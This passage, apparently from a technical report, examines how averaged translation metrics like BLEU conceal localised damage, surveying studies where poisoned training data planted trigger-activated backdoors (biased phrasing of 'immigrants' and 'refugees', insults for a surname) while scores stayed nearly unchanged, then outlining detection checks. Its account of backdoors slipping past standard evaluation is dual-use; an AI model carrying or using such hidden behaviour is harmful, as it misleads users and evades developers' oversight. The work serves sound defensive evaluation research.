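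Model size also matters. Qwen3-32B, with four times as many parameters, lost at most 0.5 COMET points on any of the six languages the paper tabulates for translation into English. This helps explain why *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no special harm to other languages in Llama 3.3 70B compressed with GGUF methods. Marie and Fujita also found almost no harm when they compressed that model to 4 bits with a GGUF method, but with BnB it lost 4.4 points when translating from Bengali and 6.2 from Zulu. The 2025 paper's apparently contrary result holds for a large model and a gentle method, and does not extend to compression in general.

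Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) compressed models to 3 bits and measured how well they predicted text in various languages. Prediction worsened most for languages in non-Latin scripts, and little more for French and Spanish than for English. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, compressed four small models to 4 bits and tested them on multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The results show how much the affected language can vary between models, although the test did not involve translation. The table gives each model's loss of accuracy in percentage points, with a minus sign for a gain.

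| Model | Average of eight languages | English | Russian | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2.3 | −0.2 | −1.6 | 2.7 | 7.0 |

Russian had the largest loss of all eight languages in one Qwen model and a small gain in the other. Arabic was barely affected in the smaller Gemma model and the worst affected in the larger one. A developer who wants to check only a few languages therefore can't reliably choose them from results on another model, even one from the same family. Soualhi attributes the very low scores to models that no longer produced a valid answer.

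### Scores on different scales

An average BLEU score is hard to interpret even when nothing has gone wrong, because BLEU's scale differs between languages. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) report spBLEU scores for Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model, of 54.1 from English into French and 25.5 from English into Korean. The mean is 39.8, about 14 points from either score. Replacing Korean with French in an average over ten pairs would raise the average by 2.9 points with no change to the model.

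Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, measured how much of a pair's score depends on each of its languages. They scored two language models on translation between 24 languages and approximated each BLEU score as a sum of three terms:

BLEU ≈ μ + α + β

Here μ is the overall average, α is an adjustment for the source language and β is an adjustment for the target language. The sum has no term for the specific pair. It accounted for 93% of the variation in scores for Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for Aya 23 8B. The target language had by far the larger influence, as the variance of average scores was 9.3 times as large across target languages as across source languages for Llama, and 3.9 times as large for Aya.

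Brinton and colleagues suggest that models may be better at understanding a language than at writing it, but note that the result may come from the way BLEU counts matching sequences. Both could be true, since BLEU also depends on how many forms a language's words can take. Either way, an average over pairs largely reflects which target languages it includes.

Test data differ between languages too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examines a mathematics test in 11 languages, on which GPT-5 scored 17.6 percentage points lower in French than in English. Most of the gap came from mistranslated questions and a program that misread French number formats, and correcting these errors reduced it to 1.2 points. Faulty reference translations can distort BLEU scores in the same way.

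Marie and Fujita consider it "methodologically unsound" to average BLEU, chrF or COMET over language pairs. That seems right for comparisons between different sets of pairs. The objection is weaker when a developer scores two versions of a model on the same pairs, because a fixed advantage for French cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

Differences in scale still affect the average. If a new version of Aya 23 35B lost a tenth of its score in French, that would be 5.4 points, while a tenth in Korean would be 2.6, so the average would count the same proportional loss about twice as heavily in French. Marchisio and colleagues avoid this by converting each change to a percentage before averaging over tasks. This weights languages more equally, but averaging still dilutes a large fall in one pair. A pair that loses a quarter of its score lowers the mean over 30 pairs by only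 0.8 percentage points.

### Gains that cancel losses

The d/K formula applies when the scores for all the other pairs stay the same. In practice some improve, and the average can then fall by less than d/K or even rise. If one of 30 pairs loses 15 points and the other 29 each gain 0.5, the average falls by less than 0.02.

Gains and losses also partly offset each other in measured scores. When Marchisio and colleagues compressed Aya 23 8B to 4 bits, its average spBLEU for translation from 22 languages into English fell from 39.5 to 39.1. That drop is below a half-point threshold, but about half of the languages lost more than half a point. Hindi and Turkish each fell by 1.2, while Italian rose by 0.6 and Spanish by 0.4. None of these changes is large, and some may be chance, but a few improvements can keep the drop in the average below the threshold even when many pairs get moderately worse.

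The problem goes back to early multilingual neural translation. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) replaced 12 separate models, one for each language pair, with a single model. The largest version's average BLEU score was 0.76 points lower than that of the separate models. English to German fell by 2.42 points, while German to English rose by 0.55. A half-point alarm on the average would have gone off, but the average would have understated the loss in English to German.

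Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They removed every document in more than one language from web text, except those that contained a text and its translation, and trained small models on the rest. Compared with models trained on the full text, BLEU rose by 0.8 points for English to German and fell by 3.3 for German to English. The paper reports that the average over six directions fell from 22.3 to 20.2. The six scores in its table average 21.2, so the fall was 1.1 points, not 2.1. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because the paper prints the individual scores beside the average.

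### Whose translations count

A plain average gives every language pair the same weight, regardless of how many people use it. In the M2M-100 results, English to Spanish counts as much as Danish to Xhosa. If a service covers 30 pairs and one that accounts for 40% of requests falls by one BLEU point, the average falls by only about 0.03.

Weighting each pair by its number of requests would turn that 0.03 into 0.4, but would almost hide losses in small languages. If a pair with 0.1% of the requests lost 15 points, the weighted average would fall by only 0.015, while the plain average would just reach the half-point threshold. Any set of weights that adds up to one will dilute the losses of some pairs. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, instead plot a separate score for each of 22 pairs and 15 models, where the drops for Arabic to Hebrew,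 English to Tamil and Khmer to English are easy to see.

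## How behaviour limited to a few inputs leaves the score almost unchanged

Scoring each language pair separately avoids averaging across pairs, but BLEU still pools its counts over the whole test set. If a new version of a system mistranslates only one name, phrase or topic, the few sentences that contain it barely change the totals.

Such targeted behaviour may arise by accident or from an attack. After retraining, a medical translation system might start to confuse one drug with another. Someone who can alter the training data might teach a system to insult a certain politician. In both cases, a word or other feature of the input, called the trigger, sets off the behaviour, and the effect on BLEU is calculated in the same way.

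### Ten wrong sentences in a thousand

Suppose ten of the 1,000 sentences in the earlier test set, where the system's BLEU was 28.4, mention a certain drug. A new version of the system gives the wrong drug name in all ten and translates everything else as before. Each wrong word can break at most 1 unigram match, 2 bigram matches, 3 trigram matches and 4 four-gram matches.

| Sequence length | Matches before | Most that ten wrong words can break | Share of matches lost |
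|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 15,000 | 10 | 0.07% |
| 2 tokens | 8,400 | 20 | 0.24% |
| 3 tokens | 5,060 | 30 | 0.59% |
| 4 tokens | 3,080 | 40 | 1.30% |

Because BLEU is a geometric mean, a small relative change in the score is roughly the plain average of the relative changes in the four precisions:

ΔBLEU / BLEU ≈ ¼ · Σ Δmₙ / mₙ

Here mₙ is the number of matches of length n, and the number of sequences in the output stays the same. The four shares in the table average 0.55%, and 0.55% of 28.4 is 0.16 points.

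Ten wrong words can lower BLEU by at most 0.16, and only if every sequence containing the drug's name had previously matched the reference. In this test set, only 14% of four-token sequences match. If the broken sequences had matched at the average rate, the ten errors would remove about six or seven matches of each length, and BLEU would fall by 0.03. Lowering BLEU by half a point would take about 32 wrong sentences in the worst case and about 160 at the average rate.

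More drastic faults lower BLEU more, but often still by less than half a point. The next table shows the drop when the same fault occurs in ten of the 1,000 sentences.

| Fault in each of the ten sentences | Fall at the average match rate | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| One word inserted | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 0.28 | 1.16 |
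| No translation at all | 0.29 | 1.16 |

The largest falls in the bottom two rows occur only if all ten translations had matched their references perfectly, which is rare. If the ten sentences were ordinary, the system could stop translating them altogether without triggering an alarm set at a half-point drop.

A wrong word in 1% of sentences lowers BLEU by at most 0.16 points, which is about the size of chance differences between systems. Papineni and colleagues' measurements imply a standard error of about 0.18 points for the difference between two separate systems on 1,000 sentences. A larger test set reduces that error but does not increase the fall. If 100 out of 10,000 sentences have the wrong drug name, the share is still 1% and the fall is still at most 0.16 points. In an average over 30 language pairs with only one affected, the fall would be at most about 0.005 points.

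The size of the fall in the score is a poor measure of the harm. A service that translates a million sentences a day with the same 1% error rate would name the wrong drug 10,000 times a day.

### When the trigger is absent

If no sentence in the test set contains the trigger, the behaviour never appears in the output, and BLEU carries no information about it. This happens easily with rare triggers. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains the trigger, and the test set is a random sample of 1,012 sentences, the size of the part of FLORES that researchers normally use for scoring. Each sentence lacks the trigger with a probability of 0.999, so the probability that all of them lack it is

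0.999¹⁰¹² ≈ 0.36

A developer would need a test set of about 3,000 sentences for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. A single wrong word in a set of that size could lower BLEU by at most about 0.005 points. Test sets tend to take several sentences from each article, so mentions of a topic cluster together, which makes a complete miss more likely than if the sentences were sampled independently.

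Many plausible triggers are rarer than one in a thousand. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports counts of sentences containing the German for "immigrants" and "help refugees" in two sets of training data, one of talks and one of news commentary. The last column of the table gives the estimated probability that each test set in the paper's experiments would contain no such sentence if the phrase were as common there as in the training data.

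| Phrase | Training data | Sentences with the phrase | Test set | Chance of no such sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | Talks, 196,900 sentences | 33 | 2,213 sentences | 69% |
| Help refugees | Talks, 196,900 sentences | 0 | 2,213 sentences | probably over 96% |
| Immigrants | News commentary, 361,400 sentences | 823 | 1,570 sentences | 3% |
| Help refugees | News commentary, 361,400 sentences | 12 | 1,570 sentences | 95% |

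The kind of text matters more here than the number of sentences, since the smaller test set would almost certainly mention immigrants and the larger one probably would not.

One of Xu and colleagues' German-to-English systems translated the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees", but it translated correctly when a sentence mentioned refugees but not helping them, or helping immigrants instead. A test set could therefore contain many sentences about refugees without triggering the error.

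Later experiments found the same precision in general-purpose language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a certain trigger. When the input contained a different but similar-looking trigger, the models they checked continued in English. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss such behaviour.

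*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger for several planted behaviours. The planted output appeared on 87% to 100% of prompts with the trigger and, in all but one case, on 0% to 4% without it. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, which occurred on 18% of prompts without the trigger. The paper attributes those cases to the model's own tendency to comply.

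### What researchers measured in translation models

Since about 2020, security researchers have planted targeted behaviours in translation models by adding altered examples to the training data, a method called poisoning. They call the planted behaviour and its trigger together a backdoor. These experiments usually report BLEU on an ordinary test set and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears.

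Xu and colleagues retrained the German-to-English system that had won WMT's 2019 competition, using poisoned data to make it write "illegal immigrants" for "immigrants". They repeated the training with five amounts of poisoned data. They tested the attack on thousands of sentences that mention immigrants and counted a translation as a success only if it contained the exact planted phrase.

| Model | Attack success rate | BLEU |
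|---|---|---|
| Published system | | 40.8 |
| Retrained on clean data | | 40.7 |
| Least poison | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| Second amount | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| Third amount | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| Fourth amount | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| Most poison | 96.4% | 40.6 |

BLEU stayed within 0.3 points of the clean retrained model at every amount of poison. The model that added "illegal" 96.4% of the time scored only 0.1 below the clean one. An alarm set to a half-point drop would have missed it, and one strict enough to catch it would also have flagged the lowest-scoring model, on which the attack almost never worked.

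In a smaller experiment with the talks data, BLEU on the official test set again stayed about the same however much poison the training data contained. Xu and colleagues then scored a separate set in which every sentence mentions immigrants. One might expect BLEU to fall on this set, since there are no unaffected sentences to dilute the errors. In the 1,000-sentence example, inserting one wrong word into every sentence would lower BLEU by about 3 points at the average match rate.

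BLEU on these sentences rose as the amount of poison increased. Xu and colleagues think the extra training text on the topic improved the rest of each translation. That improvement must have raised the score by more than the inserted word lowered it. A developer who tested exactly these sentences but looked only at BLEU would have concluded that the system had improved.

Xu and colleagues also tried the attack on three network designs. The designs averaged 25.2, 26.9 and 29.6 BLEU on the official test set, and each design's score varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points across all amounts of poison. The attack worked best on the design with the highest BLEU, so a high score does not protect against it. They suggest that a more capable model learns translations better, including malicious ones.

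Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, trained an English-to-German model to add a fixed German sentence to its translation when the input contained a trigger. They counted a success only if the whole sentence appeared. For three of the four kinds of trigger, the success rate was above 90% and BLEU was less than 0.2 points below that of a clean model. The fourth, which replaced a word with a rare synonym, succeeded 73% of the time. One of the three more successful triggers was an unusual verb tense, which a list of sensitive names and topics would not have covered.

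*Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) reports even smaller changes. Its trigger was a surname, which the poisoned models translated as an insult. The paper measures success on WMT sentences with the surname inserted and on 1,000 real tweets that already contained it. The table shows the results for the largest amount of poison.

| Language pair and model | Success, WMT sentences | Success, tweets | Change in BLEU |
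|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, Transformer | 96.7% | 93.8% | −0.02 |
| English to German, convolutional | 89.4% | 75.6% | −0.15 |
| English to German, already trained Transformer | 76.5% | 84.7% | −0.07 |
| English to Czech, Transformer | 93.6% | 90.6% | −0.03 |
| English to Czech, convolutional | 89.7% | 77.5% | −0.14 |
| English to Czech, already trained Transformer | 78.8% | 88.2% | −0.06 |

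Counting those trained with smaller amounts of poison, the paper lists 18 poisoned models, all of which scored between 0.02 and 0.15 points below their clean counterparts. The consistent drop looks like a faint sign of the poisoning, though several poisoned models share each clean baseline, so a baseline that scored slightly high by chance would make all the models compared with it look worse.

In another experiment from the same paper, the surname made the model stop translating. When the surname was the second word of a tweet, half of the translations were at most one word long. A user would notice this immediately, but if a test set didn't include the surname, none of its translations would be cut short this way.

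### Large differences in behaviour, small differences in BLEU

BLEU can have little to do with attack success, as eight German-to-English models from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) show. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, they planted each of four phrases by two methods. The second column shows how many times the trigger occurred in about 400,000 clean training sentences.

| Planted phrase | Occurrences of the trigger | Method 1: success | Method 1: BLEU | Method 2: success | Method 2: BLEU |
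|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dopey" Albert Einstein | 21 | 68.8% | 23.3 | 50.4% | 23.7 |
| "madman" Van Gogh | 14 | 91.8% | 23.1 | 92.9% | 23.7 |
| "wholesome" cigarette | 77 | 55.6% | 22.7 | 53.5% | 23.2 |
| "flat" earth | 342 | 2.6% | 23.4 | 40.1% | 23.0 |

The two Van Gogh models misbehaved almost equally often, but their scores differ by 0.6 BLEU points, enough to trigger an alarm set at half a point. With the first method, the Einstein and earth models differ by only 0.1 points, although one attack succeeded 68.8% of the time and the other 2.6%. Ranking the eight models by BLEU would therefore not show a developer which ones to distrust.

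With a much larger training set, a poisoned model scored 33.5, compared with 33.1 for the clean one. A check that flags only drops in score would not have flagged the poisoned model.

BLEU can clearly show a planted behaviour if the test set is built around it. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021) uses a second test set in which every input contains the trigger and the planted output serves as the reference. As the share of attack data in training grew, BLEU on that set climbed to about 100, while BLEU on the clean test set fell only slightly. But a developer could build the second set only if they already knew the trigger and the planted output.

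### A planted behaviour in a model with 30 language pairs

Targeted behaviour can be diluted within a test set and also averaged over language pairs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested a model that translates between English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil, which makes 30 pairs. They poisoned only the Malay-to-Javanese training data, aiming to alter translations from Indonesian to English, a pair with far more training data. The planted behaviours included changing "stage" to "orphan" and "old" to "new".

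The team tried three variants of the attack. They trained some models from scratch and others from an existing model, the small version of M2M-100. They measured BLEU with SacreBLEU on FLORES-101, and success rates on 100 Wikipedia sentences for each planted behaviour.

| Model | Malay to Javanese: BLEU | Success | Indonesian to English: BLEU | Success | Average BLEU, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
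| From scratch, clean | 16.0 | | 33.7 | | 20.6 |
| From scratch, variant 1 | 16.1 | 17.7% | 33.6 | 13.8% | 20.7 |
| From scratch, variant 2 | 16.5 | 39.8% | 33.7 | 13.3% | 20.8 |
| From scratch, variant 3 | 11.2 | 27.4% | 33.9 | 19.9% | 20.6 |
| Existing model, clean | 17.0 | | 36.5 | | 23.3 |
| Existing model, variant 1 | 16.9 | 14.3% | 36.3 | 13.1% | 23.2 |
| Existing model, variant 2 | 17.6 | 39.4% | 36.5 | 13.2% | 23.4 |
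| Existing model, variant 3 | 13.2 | 29.6% | 36.3 | 16.9% | 23.2 |

In the third variant trained from scratch, the planted behaviour appeared in about 20% of the Indonesian-to-English sentences with a trigger, although nobody had altered that pair's data. The pair's BLEU score rose by 0.2. Only Malay to Javanese showed visible damage, with its BLEU score falling from 16.0 to 11.2.

A fall of 4.8 points in one pair out of 30, almost a third of that pair's score, lowers the average by only 0.16 if nothing else changes. The reported average stayed at 20.6, so other pairs must have improved enough to hide the fall. The paper gives BLEU scores only for the two pairs in the table, but the rounded figures imply that the other 28 together gained between about 1.4 and 7.8 points, or at most 0.3 each on average.

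Wang and colleagues counted any change of more than 0.5 BLEU as substantial. The Malay-to-Javanese score changed by more than this in the second and third variants, rising in one and falling in the other. No pair exceeded the threshold in the first variant, and Indonesian to English, the pair the attack targeted, did not exceed it in any variant. Checking each pair's score would therefore have exposed the third variant, but a developer investigating the change would have looked at Malay to Javanese and might have missed the pair where most users would encounter the behaviour.

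The planted words also did not cause the fall in the Malay to Javanese score. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a side effect of the third variant's extra training text. The second variant had a higher success rate in the same pair, 39.8%, yet the pair's BLEU score rose by half a point.

They also asked native speakers to rate 50 translations from English into Malay and 50 into Indonesian, comparing the first variant with a clean model. On a ten-point scale, the average quality rating fell from 7.7 to 7.6 for Malay and from 7.4 to 7.1 for Indonesian. Human ratings are a far better measure of a sentence's quality than BLEU, but they help little with rare triggers if the sample is small.

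### How far the behaviour spreads

The success rate of a planted behaviour also varied across other language pairs, so it cannot be summarised in a single figure. In the third variant trained from scratch, the rate was 15.9% for Malay to English, 16.7% for Indonesian to Javanese and only 1.6% for Malay to Indonesian.

Shared vocabulary partly explains this pattern. When Wang and colleagues used Tamil words as triggers and poisoned the Tamil-to-Javanese training data, the attack's success rate was about 90% in that pair, about 62% from Tamil into English and Indonesian, and zero from English into Indonesian. Tamil has its own script, so its words do not appear in the other five languages. Malay and Indonesian share many words, so a trigger from one is more likely to work in the other.

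Later work found less spread between languages in general-purpose language models. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports no clear effect across languages for one trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, while in a Gemma model the effect varied widely with the amount of poisoned data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested English, Chinese and French and found that poisoning one language was largely ineffective in the others. The 20% result came from a dedicated translation model with six languages, so it may not hold for the language models that now do much of the world's translation.

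### Attacks that do lower the score

Some planted behaviours damage a model enough for ordinary tests to show it. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on English inputs without the trigger fell from 86.2% to between 68.5% and 74.1% in all six models with the smallest amount of poison, even though most of the attacks on English barely worked. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports BLEU losses of 5 to 6 points for English to Ukrainian in an attack on compressed translation models.

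Published experiments may also overstate how well planted behaviours stay hidden, because researchers demonstrating a stealthy attack have a reason to choose settings that preserve BLEU. The experiments show that an attack can have a high success rate and leave the score nearly unchanged, but not how often that would happen if someone tampered with a real system.

### Small changes without tampering

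A small change in BLEU is not evidence of tampering either, because retraining with a new random seed also produces one. Xu and colleagues' clean model scored 0.1 points below the published system it was meant to reproduce. Their five poisoned models varied by 0.4 points, with no steady trend as the amount of poison increased, which looks more like random variation in training than an effect of the attack.

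Suppose that one retrained model in 1,000 contains a planted behaviour, and that BLEU changes by similar amounts in clean and poisoned models. About one in 1,000 of the models whose score fell by 0.2 points would then be poisoned, the same share as among models whose score did not change. Developers who treated every small fall as suspicious would investigate hundreds of harmless updates and still miss poisoned models whose scores stayed level or rose.

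## Checks that find a localised change

To find out whether an update has damaged one language pair, or a few kinds of sentence, a developer has to look at pairs, sentences and words separately. The easiest checks reuse scores the developer already has. Others take more work because they need human readers, specially written test sentences or a search through the training data.

### Reporting every pair

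A developer who averages scores over 30 language pairs already has a score for each pair, so reporting all 30 requires no further evaluation. The old and new scores can be used to make a table of the change for each pair, with the largest fall and the spread (the standard deviation of the changes) beside the average. If one pair falls by 5 points and the other 29 stay the same, the average falls by 0.17, but the largest fall is 5 and the spread is 0.9. If all 30 pairs fell by 0.17, the average would fall by the same amount, but the spread would be zero.

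Papineni and colleagues' measurements suggest that, on 1,000 sentences, the standard error of the change in one pair is about 0.18 points. After a harmless update, chance alone would therefore give the 30 changes a spread of about 0.18, and the largest fall would typically be almost 0.4. A spread of 0.9 is far larger than chance would be expected to produce.

*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) shows how results for each language can reveal differences that an average hides. It compares two language models' answers to the same 500 prompts in 23 languages, with a third model as judge. The first model's win rate was 0.49 higher than the second's on average, but the difference ranged from −0.21 in English to 0.93 in Hebrew. The difference was statistically significant with a few prompts in Hebrew, but not with 300 in Chinese.

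A table of scores for each language pair still misses behaviour that affects only a few sentences in a pair. In the published attacks on translation models, the attacked pair's score often changed by 0.2 points or less.

### False alarms in 30 tests

Testing each pair for a significant fall creates a new problem. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a fall when nothing has changed, so 30 tests produce 1.5 false alarms on average after a harmless update. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

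1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 30 pairs, a fall counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even when the pairs share test sentences and their errors are related. WMT uses the correction, according to Kreutzer and colleagues. The correction also requires more resampling, because 0.0017 corresponds to fewer than two of the 1,000 draws in SacreBLEU's default bootstrap. The default randomisation test uses 10,000 repetitions, so it can estimate such a small p-value more precisely.

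*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) recommends the Holm procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer falls. But its thresholds rise slowly. After ten significant falls, the next p-value still has to be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

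Dror and colleagues applied the procedure to two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages. The programs differed significantly in 11 languages at the uncorrected 5% level, and in six after the Holm correction. The published p-values show that plain Bonferroni, which is stricter, would have picked the same six.

Both corrections make real falls easier to miss. A developer can instead flag pairs at the uncorrected level, retest only those on another 1,000 sentences, and count a fall only if it is significant both times. The table compares the three approaches for a real fall in one pair, assuming a standard error of 0.18 and one-sided tests for a fall.

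| | No correction | Bonferroni | Second test for flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm in 30 unchanged pairs | 79% | 5% | 7% |
| Missed true falls of 0.3 points | 49% | 90% | 74% |
| Missed true falls of 0.5 points | 13% | 56% | 24% |
| Missed true falls of 1.0 point | under 0.1% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

Testing the flagged language pairs a second time raises nearly as few false alarms as the Bonferroni correction and misses far fewer falls of half a BLEU point. It needs more reference translations, but only for those pairs. Bonferroni suits a researcher who wants to publish a claim about a particular language. The second test is better for a developer looking for damage, because missing a fall is worse than spending an extra hour on scoring.

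### Comparing the outputs

A fall in one pair's score does not show which sentences caused it. To find them, a developer can translate the same text with both versions, score every sentence and sort the sentences by how much their scores changed. The free program *compare-mt* (Neubig, Dou and colleagues, 2019) does this by taking the references and two systems' outputs and showing the sentences with the largest differences in either direction.

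They tried it on an older statistical system and a neural one, both translating from Slovak to English. The neural system had the higher BLEU score, 24.0 against 22.4. But in one of the ten most extreme sentences, it turned the name "Beth Israel" into "Beat Isaill". The statistical system got the name right and also did better on rare words in general.

Sorting translations by how many chrF points they lost makes rare failures practical to find, because the worst ones appear at the top of the list. In the quantised version of M2M-100, only about one translation in 11,000 lost more than 50 points, so someone reading at random might go through thousands of sentences without finding one.

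chrF suits this job better than BLEU, which is often zero for a single sentence. But a missing "not" or a wrong digit changes few characters, so chrF may leave such a sentence far down the list. A learned metric may rank it higher, though it may also put harmless changes of punctuation near the top.

Neubig and colleagues also compare the systems word by word. For each n-gram x, the program counts how often each system's output matches it in the references, which gives m₁ and m₂, and calculates

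p(x) = (m₁ + α) / (m₁ + m₂ + 2α)

The constant α stops n-grams with very few matches from getting extreme values. An n-gram's value is near 1 when nearly all its matches come from the first system, and near 0 when nearly all come from the second. In the Slovak experiment, the neural system matched "hemisphere" five times and the statistical system never did, because it had learned to write "hemispher".

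This list would show the wrong drug name in the earlier example with ten affected sentences. If the old version matched the name ten times and the new version never did, then with α set to 1, p would be 11/12, or 0.92. That would have been the second-highest value among the published examples in the Slovak comparison.

Counting matched words can miss an inserted word, because a model that writes "illegal immigrants" for "immigrants" still matches "immigrants". To find insertions, the developer can count every word in the two outputs and look for words that the new version uses far more often. This count needs no references, so the developer can run it on any text in the source language, including text much larger than a test set, which is more likely to contain a rare trigger.

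Comparing outputs works best after compression, which leaves many translations unchanged. Retraining rewords many sentences harmlessly, so there are more differences to read. If the old version already had the fault, both outputs contain it and the comparison won't reveal it.

### Wrong languages and empty outputs

A developer can use a language identification program to label every output, then compare how many outputs from the old and new versions are in the wrong language for each language pair. The program will make some mistakes, especially with short sentences and closely related languages such as Malay and Indonesian. If it mislabels 1% of sentences in the right language, it will flag about 10 in every 1,000 for both versions, so a rise from 10 to 12 means little, but a rise from 10 to 60 needs an explanation.

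This check is useful even to a developer who uses learned metrics. Knowles and colleagues warn that metrics built on multilingual embeddings may give high scores to output in the wrong language if they do not account for the intended language. For example, a good English translation could score well when the user asked for Chinese, because the two translations have nearly the same meaning.

Empty outputs are even easier to count. Knowles and colleagues also note that some learned metrics have given them surprisingly high scores in past tests. A few empty outputs barely change BLEU, but a count of empty lines finds them immediately. Counting outputs that are much shorter or longer than their source catches related faults, such as translations that break off or repeat themselves.

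Neither count can detect a fluent translation of normal length that says the wrong thing in the right language.

### Targeted test sets

A developer can check for wrong meanings with a targeted test set, which contains many examples of one phenomenon, such as negation. Each source sentence is paired with a way to recognise a correct translation, and the developer calculates a pass rate for each phenomenon. Unlike BLEU, a pass rate does not mix reversed meanings with harmless differences in wording.

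WMT has used such sets, which it calls test suites, for years. WMT26's rationale is that large language models can have serious flaws that are hard to see when most of their output is good. One suite for English to Russian grew from 350 sentences in 2022 to 1,232 in 2023. Its developers wrote rules, including word patterns and lists of accepted translations, so that a program could judge most outputs. WMT's 2023 results for GPT-4 show why separate scores are useful. The model did well in most language pairs and on text written by ordinary users, but had trouble with the gender of the speaker and with legal text.

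Word patterns cannot cover every correct translation. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) attaches plain-language rules to each example and uses a language model, called the verifier, to check translations against them. The first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. For each one, a contributor writes a source text, a correct translation and one or more rules. A website then runs up to ten translation models on the text. The example qualifies only if the human translation passes and nearly all the models fail. Another contributor then reviews it.

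One English source sentence is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a form of "sestra", which implies that they are women. Under the rule for this example, the verifier must reject that word because the nurses are men.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the text examples. The table compares the pass rate with two general measures of quality on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen 3.7 Plus served as both the verifier and the general judge, but it did not see the rules when acting as the general judge. The COMET version here uses no reference translation.

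| Translator | Passed all rules | General judge | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.8% | 81.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 87.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 89.7 | 65.3 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 66.0 | 69.8 |

COMET ranked the four in the opposite order to their pass rates, and the judge ranked both language models above the human translators. The human pass rate is high by design, since a translation had to pass for its example to qualify. But 22 people fluent in the languages rated a sample of 317 examples, and they also preferred the human translations. They gave the human translations 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0 without seeing the rules, and 90.8 and 68.1 when shown them.

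Another experiment suggests why the general judge did so badly. When models received the rules along with the source text, their average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When they first had to write their own rules, it reached only 13.0%. The models could usually avoid a mistake when given the relevant rule, but they rarely identified the risk without it, so a judge without the rule is likely to overlook the same mistake.

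The benchmark is less suitable for checking an update. Its examples are difficult on purpose, and a model that passes 2% of them has almost nothing left to lose. Coverage is also thin for many languages, with only 13 examples involving Javanese. A developer can use the same format with easier sentences that the old version translates correctly, and see whether the new version still does. A few rules might look like this:

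| Phenomenon | Source sentence | What the translation must convey |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Smith says the drug is not safe for children under 12. | The speaker is Smith. |
| Number | The same sentence | The age limit is 12. |
| Negation | The same sentence | The drug is unsafe for these children. |
| Gender | The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record. | The nurses are men. |
| Political term | The town voted to help refugees. | The town voted to help, and the text adds no description of the refugees. |

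Each rule states what a correct translation conveys, because a rule that only banned one known insult would pass a model that had switched to another. Verifiers can make mistakes. The human translations in the benchmark passed 99.8% of the time with Qwen 3.7 Plus but only 90.0% with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A developer should therefore use the same verifier for both versions of the model and read the sentences that only the new version fails.

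### Searching the training data

If someone has planted a behaviour through the training data, it may be easier to detect in that data than in the model's output. A data check takes the training sentences and their translations and returns a list of suspicious pairs to remove before training. It can't find damage from compression, which happens after training, and a developer who has only the finished model can't use it.

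*Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-step method for finding words that do not belong in a translation.

1. A program aligns the words of each source sentence with those of its translation and collects phrase pairs, such as the German for "immigrants" with "illegal immigrants".
2. For each phrase pair that occurs often enough, the method takes a sample of the sentences that contain it.
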